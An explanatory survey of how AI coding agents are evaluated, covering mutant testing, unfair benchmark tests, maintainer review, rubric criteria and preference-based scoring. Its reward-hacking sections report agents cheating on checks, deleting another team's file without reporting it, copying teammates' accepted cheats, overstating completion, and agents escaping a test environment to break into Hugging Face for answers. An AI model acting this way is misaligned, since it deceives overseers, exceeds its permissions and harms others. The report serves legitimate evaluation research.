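| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

Even the best suites missed 44.5% of the mutants. Most of the tests were correct, but they left much untested. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. This slightly overstates the quality of the software, since a program that passes 91.8% of 679 tests still fails about 56 of them. Even so, an agent has weak grounds for calling a program finished just because all the tests it wrote pass.

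The 55.5% probably understates how many ordinary faults the suites would catch, because the researchers deliberately kept mutants that affect very little else. A real fault in a login form, for example, can make dozens of tests fail. But few users write specifications as detailed as the benchmark's. On 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.5% of the mutants with the benchmark's specification and only 4.0% with the developers' own documentation.

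### Why the working program did not help

Egashira and colleagues tested whether agents score low because they are unsure what the program should do and avoid testing anything doubtful. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the working original as well as the specification. The share of its tests that were correct rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

An agent can run a working program to get the right output for any input, but it still has to think of the input. For example, the code-search tool ast-grep accepts several files at once, and one mutant ignored the second file. Opus 5 caught it with a two-file test, but Sol's test used only one file. Running the original program on that file would have confirmed that Sol's test was correct, but the mutant would still have passed it.

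Sol also wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, while Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer. Letting Sol reason for longer helped far more than the working program did, raising its score from 31.3% at the lowest effort setting to 46.5% at the highest tested.

Access to the original might help more when an agent tries the right input but doesn't examine the output closely. For example, another ast-grep mutant produced a setup script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5 requested the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned certain commands, so the wrong script passed. With the original, Opus 5 could have compared the two scripts. Only Sol took part in this experiment, so it is unclear whether a model that already chooses its inputs well would benefit.

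### Writing the checklist and finding the faults

TestSuiteBench covers only command-line programs. In *WebTestBench*, which covers web applications, a model first turns the user's request into a checklist of up to 20 items, then operates the application and marks each item as passed or failed.

The benchmark has 100 applications built with Lovable. People wrote checklists for the applications, with 1,750 items in total, and found that the applications failed 448 of them. If an application had fewer than three faults, they requested more features or changed the original request until it had at least three.

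All ten models left out at least a third of the items on the human checklists. They covered 76% to 83% of the items about ordinary features but only 40% to 54% of those about constraints, the rules that the application must enforce. A request for a room-booking system may not mention that two people can't book the same room at the same time, so a model working from the request can easily omit that rule.

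To separate the two stages, the researchers gave four of the models the human checklist and had them do only the testing. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported faults that are real) with recall (the share of real faults that the model reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives averages over applications, so each F1 differs somewhat from what its row's precision and recall would produce.

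| Model | Own checklist: precision | Own checklist: recall | Own checklist: F1 | Human checklist: precision | Human checklist: recall | Human checklist: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1 | 19.7 | 21.9 | 61.0 | 47.4 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.8 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 47.0 | 63.4 | 46.8 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 34.6 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 53.4 | 38.7 | 40.9 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 34.8 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 44.3 | 30.4 | 31.9 |

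A complete checklist roughly doubled the F1 of the two closed models, but even with a human checklist, no model reached an F1 of 50. This suggests that more F1 is lost in the testing stage than through incomplete checklists, which *WebTestBench* calls the major bottleneck.

A rough calculation supports this. Sonnet 4.5 found 47.4% of the faults with the human checklist and 19.7% with its own, which suggests that its own checklist covered only about 42% of the faults (19.7 / 47.4). If it had tested that checklist perfectly, with no false alarms, its F1 would have been about 59 (2 × 0.42 / 1.42), compared with the 49 it reached with the human checklist. The difference is larger for the other models, at 69 against 47 for GPT-5.1, 70 against 41 for Step-3.5-Flash and 89 against 32 for MiMo-V2-Flash.

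Constraints are an exception, at least for the two closed models. A violation such as a double booking is easy to spot once someone thinks to test for it. The human checklist raised Sonnet 4.5's F1 on constraints from 22.5 to 66.7, while by the same calculation, testing its own checklist perfectly would have raised it only to about 44.

The models missed some faults because they tended to pass an item when they had seen no clear evidence either way. This leads directly to false acceptances, and a longer checklist won't prevent it. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones would probably do better, though not necessarily by the same amount at both stages.

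### Correct repairs that failed

False rejections went unnoticed for a long time in SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known tests of coding agents. In each of its 500 problems, a model must repair a fault in an existing Python project, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a corrected version of an older benchmark. Three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

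In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many unfair tests had survived this review. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
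|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation that the description doesn't ask for | 35.5% |
| Tests cover features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails every test that depends on the import. In another, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

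The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them, and unfair tests are most likely to turn up among such problems. Even so, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. If those 82 were impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, so the remaining failures were weak evidence of the models' ability.

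OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't clearly call for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce details of some original descriptions or repairs.

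These two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the problem doesn't state, remembering the original repair is one of the few ways to pass, so the unfair problems favour models that saw the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. The company now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

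This second audit also found false acceptances. Some tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete repairs passed. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents. These errors are probably easier to overlook, because nobody has a reason to investigate a pass.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Some of those passes could be incomplete repairs, and others lucky guesses at an unstated requirement.

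### Passing a check without meeting the requirement

An agent can also satisfy a check without meeting the requirement behind it. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming. For example, a shopping list would pass checkpoint 5 if it showed milk and bread after every reload, whatever the user had entered. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that the problem can arise in training, when a model learns an unintended solution because that solution earns a high reward.

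A gamed check looks to a tester like any other false acceptance. Ordinary faults occur whether or not the suite tests for them, but a gaming agent's faults are concentrated where the suite can't detect them. A suite that catches 90% of mutants might therefore catch a much smaller share of this agent's faults.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives further figures.

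| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Of the twenty models tested, the seven with the lowest cheating rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. The spread between models is much too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean little. Each scenario accounts for four percentage points, so a rate of 4.1% could mean that a model nearly always cheats in one scenario or occasionally cheats in many.

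The rates also don't measure the share of passed checkpoints that are false, because Gray Swan tests a broader kind of misbehaviour. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. An agent that does that might well take shortcuts with a test suite, but the two behaviours aren't the same.

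An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often in a team where it can read the others' submissions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see what others had done. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

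### What builders of coding agents report

Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations between February and May 2026 (*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, 2026). Eighteen said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was really good.

Some of them had seen gaming first-hand. One said, "Once a metric becomes widely accepted, people start gaming it," and described a model that scored highly because it had learned the scoring rules, but produced terrible results. Another said that developers deliberately optimised for public benchmarks, which became useless as a reference within about three months.

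One interviewee also complained about false rejections, saying that teams judge agents by existing tests simply because they have them, even when the tests are out of date and the agent has found a better solution. OpenAI's audits make this believable, though people who build agents have some interest in blaming the tests.

The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur in practice and affect how teams work. They don't show how common the problems are in the industry, because 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies and the researchers found participants partly through their own contacts.

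### The same weakness in ratings

Raters can make both kinds of error too. The participant who gave NewsMeter at least 2 out of 3 accepted an application that only simulated its central feature. A convincing interface may have influenced the rating, but confirming this would require showing raters applications with identical faults and different levels of polish, which none of the rating studies described earlier did.

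There is somewhat better evidence that models often miss text and pictures that look finished but don't match the request. *WebTestBench* includes items about content, such as whether every picture on a page about iPhones shows one. Models found content faults harder to detect than any other kind. Their best F1 on content was 15.3 when they used their own checklists and only 38.2 when they used the human checklist.

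Agents' confident descriptions of their work pose a similar risk. Agents in Xuan's simulated software company often said their work was complete when it went on to fail its tests, but the study doesn't show how often such claims would persuade a reviewer who also tried the software.

### Hidden checks and fresh checks

The most obvious defence against gaming is to hide the checks, because an agent can't tailor its work to a test it knows nothing about. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data.

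But hidden checks can leak. The tests in SWE-bench Verified were hidden during each attempt, but the projects and their repairs had been public for years. The interface that Zhang and colleagues required also revealed much about their hidden game tests. Agents may also look for the answers. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

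Hiding a bad check also makes it more likely to reject sound work. For example, an agent that can't read the test for `get_annotation` has to guess that name instead of copying it from the test.

New checks work better against memorised answers, because a model can't have trained on a test that didn't exist yet. But they take a lot of work. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that building the environment in which tests run is the biggest challenge and that nobody sees the effort behind it. New checks also make scores hard to compare with earlier ones, and they introduce new mistakes. OpenAI proposed SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for a benchmark with unfair tests, but SWE-bench Pro turned out to have unfair tests too.

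Hiding or replacing checks does not make them more accurate, so false acceptances and false rejections remain. An evaluator who can make only one improvement should probably run the checks on mutants, which reveal false acceptances, and on a second correct design, which reveals false rejections.

### Reading the code as well as running it

Some violations never show up when a program runs. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined tests with code review. It gave coding agents 20 programming projects, mostly in C++, from a platform that a university uses to test students' work. Tests of the finished program made up 80% of the score, and code review made up the other 20%. The review used fixed rules to find clear violations, such as forbidden libraries, and a language model to find subtler ones, including code that exploits a weakness in the tests.

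The review found agents that used forbidden features of the programming language, altered files they were supposed to leave alone, or saved their work locally without submitting it. Most of the reported problems were ordinary failures to follow instructions, so the study provides more evidence of careless work than of gaming.

Its scores also show that review can't replace tests. On the harder projects, where agents started with no code, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Pro wrote code that followed most of the rules but mostly didn't work. It had the best review score of any combination, 94.2 out of 100, but scored only 35.5 on the tests.

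Lu and colleagues checked the reviewing model by comparing its verdicts on rule violations with the majority verdicts of several people. The verdicts differed in roughly one case in seven (85.2% agreement, with a kappa of 0.71). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about half the cases, so the high agreement isn't just a result of nearly everything passing.

The weighting is a bigger weakness. A program that passed every test by exploiting them and got nothing for code review would score 80, above the best agent's average of 77.85. If the aim is to stop gaming, a confirmed violation should disqualify a program however well it does on everything else, as should a critical failure.

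Catching one cheat may not prevent the next. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated when they could see a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. About the same share, 33%, cheated when they had no example, though the two figures come from different conditions. Deleting rejected work from the shared record might be more effective than labelling it as rejected.

Nobody has a complete list of gaming cases, so it is also hard to know how many reviewers miss. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants a loophole in each task so that a program can detect whether an agent used it. This reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes but misses uses of loopholes that nobody knows about. An evaluator could also use the same runs to test how often a reviewer catches gaming.

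### Combining different kinds of evidence

Lyu and colleagues surveyed 80 practitioners about how effective various remedies were. Of those who answered, 78.2% considered it effective to evaluate in layers, by running automatic checks first, using model judges only where necessary, and keeping the tasks private and up to date. In addition, 75% said the same of deciding how to verify the work before assigning it, and 70.5% of using results from real operation, such as how many faults the agent prevents. These are opinions, and the percentages are too similar to establish which remedy works best.

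Combining different kinds of evidence is likely to help more than collecting more of the same kind. Egashira and colleagues pooled the test suites of Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which individually missed about 46%, 62% and 62% of the mutants. If these misses were unrelated, about 18% of the mutants would escape all three suites (0.46 × 0.62 × 0.62), but 41% did. The models' tests tend to miss the same things, so adding a second or third model's tests helps much less than the individual miss rates suggest.

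Code review and tests are less likely to make the same mistakes because they can catch different faults, such as a forbidden library that no test would reveal or a crash that a reviewer reading the code would miss. These studies did not measure how much their mistakes overlap.

Requiring several kinds of approval increases false rejections. If tests and review each wrongly reject 5% of sound applications, and their mistakes are unrelated, nearly 10% of sound applications will fail at least one. When tests and review disagree, it is better to have a person look at the evidence than to reject the application automatically. For the shopping list, that person might only need to close the tab and open it again.

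## Checkpoint results compared with expert review and user preference

Even if the shopping list passed all ten checkpoints, a programmer who had to maintain it might turn it down because the code is tangled, and the user might prefer a rival page that looks nicer. Passing checkpoints, expert acceptance and user preference are different outcomes, so each needs separate evidence. An expert usually reads the code and decides whether to take responsibility for it, while a user normally sees only the running application.

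Most of the evidence on expert acceptance comes from open-source projects. In these projects, a contributor submits a code change, called a patch or pull request, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version.

### METR's first comparison of tests and review

In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Research Update*, which compared the two kinds of evaluation on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, which came from the developers' solutions.

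The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks by hand and found none ready to merge.

| Problem found in review | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
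| Faults in formatting or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

One of the four passing patches had a functional fault that the tests missed. Most of the other problems involved things the tests didn't cover, such as documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the task had originally taken.

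Four passing patches is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would include no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study in March. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three well-known Python projects, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch, and they ignored missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any.

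The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each model's merge rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rates, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. The published figures imply that the maintainers would have merged a little under 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests.

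Surprisingly, maintainers rejected about 15 of the 47 human patches in the baseline, even though their own projects had accepted them. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally rely on, and the projects' standards may have changed since the patches were accepted. On average, maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so some rejections were probably over small points. The baseline is also imprecise because it includes only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example anywhere from 43% to 63%.

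The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the original problem. The first is a matter of style, but the other two are functional faults that better tests could have caught.

The reasons for failure changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. That model, from September 2025, was the newest in the study, so the gap may be quite different for current agents. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments.

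METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, to find out how often the tests reject good work. The maintainers would have merged a failed patch for only one problem. OpenAI found that many of the same benchmark's tests are unfair, but both findings could be right. OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also have real faults. METR's sample was also small, so one problem in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

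### Turning a merge decision into criteria

Having maintainers review every patch is slow and expensive. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, records their standards as criteria beforehand. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, for which more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task. The evaluator checks each criterion in one of several ways:

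| What the criterion covers | How the evaluator checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs hidden tests, which a model may first adapt to the agent's function names and wording |
| Existing features, build and formatting | Runs the project's own commands |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Compares the files and lines changed with set limits, sometimes with a model's help |
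| Code quality | Has a model read the patch against a written criterion |

The check in the third row can catch empty tests. If an agent's test also passes on the unrepaired code, it can't be testing the repair.

Maintainers label a criterion a blocker if they would refuse to merge a patch that failed it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. If six of ten patches clear every blocker and each of the six earns 80% of the weighted points, the benchmark score is 48%, although 60% of the patches count as mergeable. The score can therefore never exceed the share of mergeable patches.

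Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps this method but draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blockers. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness, which covers requirements that an agent should be able to infer. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both.

Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5% at the launch in October 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best result in the comparison accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Weaker models' scores fell much more with the new version. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% on FrontierCode 1.1 to 17.7%, while Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. The tasks grew and the criteria became stricter at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the drop.

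### How much of the reviewer's judgement remains

FrontierCode's criteria still involve a good deal of judgement, though most of it comes before the agent starts work. One task is to write a function that prints every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but a blocker requires the whole message to go through the function. This is sensible because the message would be split if someone later changed where the function prints. Another maintainer might still have merged the patch and tidied it up afterwards.

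No checkpoint on the program's behaviour could catch this, which is a strong argument for having such criteria. But METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had merged, so reviewers probably differ on what counts as a blocker and what is a minor complaint. Writing the criteria down means that every model is judged by the same standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is right.

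Grading also involves judgement when a model decides whether the code meets a criterion such as readability, or rewrites a hidden test to fit the agent's design. To guard against errors, Lu and colleagues have each task's author try to earn a passing score with a deliberately incomplete patch, then write a correct patch with a different design to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. These checks serve the same purposes as mutants and a second reference implementation, respectively.

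Lu and colleagues state that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria. They don't report testing this by having maintainers review a fresh set of agents' patches and comparing their decisions with the automatic ones. They report an 81% improvement on SWE-bench Pro, but describe it in one place as fewer false acceptances and in another as fewer false acceptances and false rejections. In 80% of the newer version's tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch that the project merged, often because reviewers found cases that the original had overlooked. The criteria may therefore be stricter than the maintainers were at the time.

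### Exploring an application before judging it

The fullest study of users' preferences is *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026). It aims to predict which of two web applications people would choose, using 369 requests from users of an internal voting site at the technology company Tencent. Half of the requests are no longer than 105 characters. Three models drafted acceptance criteria for each request, a majority vote merged the drafts, and experts reviewed the result. Of the 5,088 criteria, 2,706 concern functions, 1,447 content and 935 appearance.

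Liu and colleagues try to keep a browser agent from reporting hidden controls as missing features by separating exploration from scoring:

1. A program attaches a counter to every JavaScript statement in the application. Code coverage is the share of statements that have run at least once.
2. An agent explores the application as a software tester would, for up to 100 steps. It sees neither the code nor the criteria. If three actions in a row add no coverage, a second model reads the code that hasn't run yet and suggests what to try.
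3. A program merges pages that are essentially the same and maps which actions lead from one to another.
4. Models score the application from the recorded actions, page contents and screenshots.

If the shopping list shows its bin icon only when the mouse pointer is over an item, the run count for the statements that delete an item would stay at zero until the agent found the icon. Based on that zero count, the second model could suggest looking for a way to delete something.

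The suggestions helped moderately. On 360 applications built by Claude Opus 5, they raised the median share of functions that ran from 91.9% to 94.3% and cut the number of applications below 90% from 139 to 99. They barely helped the worst applications. The number below 70% fell by only two, mostly because crashes and broken pages kept functions from running, as they would for a user.

Coverage can't reveal missing code. A shopping list with no delete feature could reach 100%, and if the page has no code to refuse blank items, an agent looking at the coverage figures would see no reason to enter one. A statement also counts as covered once it runs, even if the agent never checks its result.

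Separating the stages doesn't entirely remove the tester's errors. The judge marks a functional criterion as met only if the records show the feature working, so a feature the tester never tried counts as missing. The usability score is fairer because it counts an untested path as neither a strength nor a weakness.

### Two thirds of the score is a rating

The criteria determine only part of an application's score. Models also rate its visual aesthetics, from up to five screenshots, and its usability, from the record of the exploration. For each rating, one model lists strengths, another lists defects, and a third checks both lists against the evidence and gives a score. This check runs five times, and the final rating is the average after dropping the highest and lowest scores.

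Liu and colleagues then convert every component to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and combine them:

overall = (aesthetics + usability + requirement alignment) / 3

Requirement alignment is the average of the three kinds of criteria. All 2,706 functional criteria together therefore account for one ninth of the result.

The table gives raw scores for five of the 17 models, before conversion.

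| Model | Overall rank | Aesthetics (0–100) | Usability (0–100) | Functional criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 53.5 | 69.6 | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 59.1 | 64.7 | 95.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 44.7 | 64.7 | 97.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 17 | 41.4 | 52.3 | 87.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 met the most functional criteria but came sixth. It was also the judge, which might suggest favouritism, but a Gemini model that judged the same evidence ranked it second on those criteria. Most models met well over 90% of the criteria, so these do little to distinguish between good applications, which varied far more in appearance.

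### Agreement with 197 votes

To compare the scores with human preferences, Liu and colleagues drew 200 votes from the same internal site, 197 of which still had two usable applications. Six annotators reviewed every vote and corrected those they considered careless, so the final votes partly reflect the annotators' judgment. The application with the higher overall score was also the preferred one in 168 of the 197 pairs (85.3%).

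| Difference between the two overall scores | Pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 65 | 73.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 86.7% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0% |

This is a good result. Guessing would produce 50%, and Li and colleagues' two experts, working without a checklist, agreed on 91% of web page pairs, excluding ties. The pattern in the table is also reassuring, since close contests are where people would disagree too.

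The 85.3% agreement with people is for the combined score. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the acceptance criteria alone would have matched people's choices, so the figure can't show that meeting more criteria makes users happier.

The single disagreement in the bottom row shows why a preference doesn't prove that an application works. Two models each built a Sudoku game. One version looked polished but crashed when the player started the main game, while the other looked sparse but worked. The benchmark ranked the working game higher, but the human voter chose the one that crashed. The voter may have cared more about appearance or may not have reached the crash. The benchmark's ranking was therefore wrong as a prediction of the vote but right about which game worked.

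### What a rank correlation leaves open

Liu and colleagues also compared their ranking of the 17 models with the one on Code Arena, the public voting site. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The result was 0.890, so the squared differences add up to 90 and a model's two ranks typically differ by about 2.3 places.

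Liu and colleagues say the two rankings broadly agree on four tiers: the top five models, the next five, the next four and the last three. If two rankings agreed exactly on those tiers but ordered the models randomly within each, their correlation would average 0.93. A correlation of 0.890 is therefore good evidence that WebCraftBench can separate strong models from weak ones, but it is not evidence for the exact order of the top five.

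It provides even less support for individual verdicts. Suppose that one model meets 90% of the criteria and another meets 80%, and that the judge gets 15% of its verdicts wrong at random. The first model would score 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or 78%, and the second 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 71%. With 5,088 criteria, the better model would almost certainly still score higher. But a developer who received the list of failed criteria would waste a lot of time on features that already worked.

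The experiment with a second judge had a similar result. When Gemini 3.7 Flash scored the same evidence, 130 of the 136 pairs of models stayed in the same order, but the average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7, and MiniMax M3's share of functional criteria met rose from 87.2% to 92.8%. The two judges must have given different verdicts on at least one in 18 of that model's functional criteria. It is unknown which judge was right, because Liu and colleagues report no human check of verdicts on individual criteria.

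The correlation between aesthetics and usability was 0.85 across model averages but only 0.36 across individual applications, so a user can't infer much about how well a page works from how good it looks.

### Rules and model judgements in 24 metrics

WebCraftBench uses models for all its scoring. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark with the same first author, combines model judgements with fixed rules. It uses 1,572 real requests and scores each resulting application on 24 metrics, grouped into nine perspectives such as code quality, accessibility and functional alignment.

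The rules use established tools such as Google's Lighthouse and linters, which search code for known kinds of mistakes. Model judges handle questions that need interpretation. If the request is for a minimalist Pomodoro timer, for example, a judge receives a checklist with items such as starting, pausing and resetting the timer, and assesses how closely the application matches it.

The judge for functional alignment reads the code without running the application, so it could give credit for a "Pause" button that has code but never responds. WebCraftBench's exploration stage is partly a response to this weakness. Liu and colleagues had people inspect 50 results for each rule-based metric. They also ran the model judges three times on 50 requests and found that repeated scores varied much less than scores for different models. This repeat test would not detect a judge that consistently gives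 credit for buttons that don't work.

To combine the metrics, they surveyed people at a partner company and kept 141 responses. Participants ranked the nine perspectives by importance, and each perspective earned points for its position. The published weights imply 8 points for first place, 7 for second and so on down to 0. A perspective's weight is its share of all the points, and that weight is split among its metrics.

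The resulting weights are fairly similar, ranging from 13.8% for functional alignment to 9.0% for visual quality. This is partly due to the method, which would give even a perspective that everybody ranked first only 8 / 36, or 22%. With weights this similar, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting came first overall out of 14 systems despite having the lowest accessibility score.

Visual quality ranked last in the survey, although the Sudoku voter preferred a better-looking page to a working game. People may well say that appearance matters least and then vote for the better-looking page, but neither study had the same people do both. Opinions also depend on who answers. Designers gave visual quality a weight of 20.8%, but only two designers took part.

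### Which decision each kind of evidence can support

Tests are more informative when work fails than when it passes. In METR's larger study, maintainers would have merged a failed patch for one problem in 27, but they would have turned down more than 60% of the patches that passed. A team can therefore use tests to choose which patches a maintainer should review. Over 40% of the five models' patches failed, so screening them out would have considerably reduced the maintainers' work. A team would still need a reviewer, or criteria as detailed as FrontierCode's, to decide which of the remaining patches to merge.

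Tests and people tend to agree when differences in quality are large. They agree less as agents improve, because most work then passes the tests and the remaining differences are in qualities the tests don't measure. When METR's maintainers reviewed newer models' work, the failures they found shifted towards code quality. In WebCraftBench, nearly all the models met more than 90% of the functional criteria, and appearance distinguished them more. Stricter checkpoints can delay this divergence, as FrontierCode 2.0 did by adding thoroughness.

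Preference votes are useful for choosing between two models or two designs that both work. They are a poor basis for deciding whether to release an application, because a voter may never reach the screen that crashes and is unlikely to notice barriers like those the three blind testers reported. A release decision needs checkpoints on essential features. Each failure should be confirmed individually, because a model judge can rank applications well and still be wrong about a particular button.

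None of these studies had expert reviewers and users judge the same applications, so how often the two groups would disagree is unknown. They have different things at stake. Someone who wants a shopping list app for one holiday has little reason to care whether a maintainer would merge its code. But if they plan to keep adding features for years, the maintainer's objections will probably affect them too.
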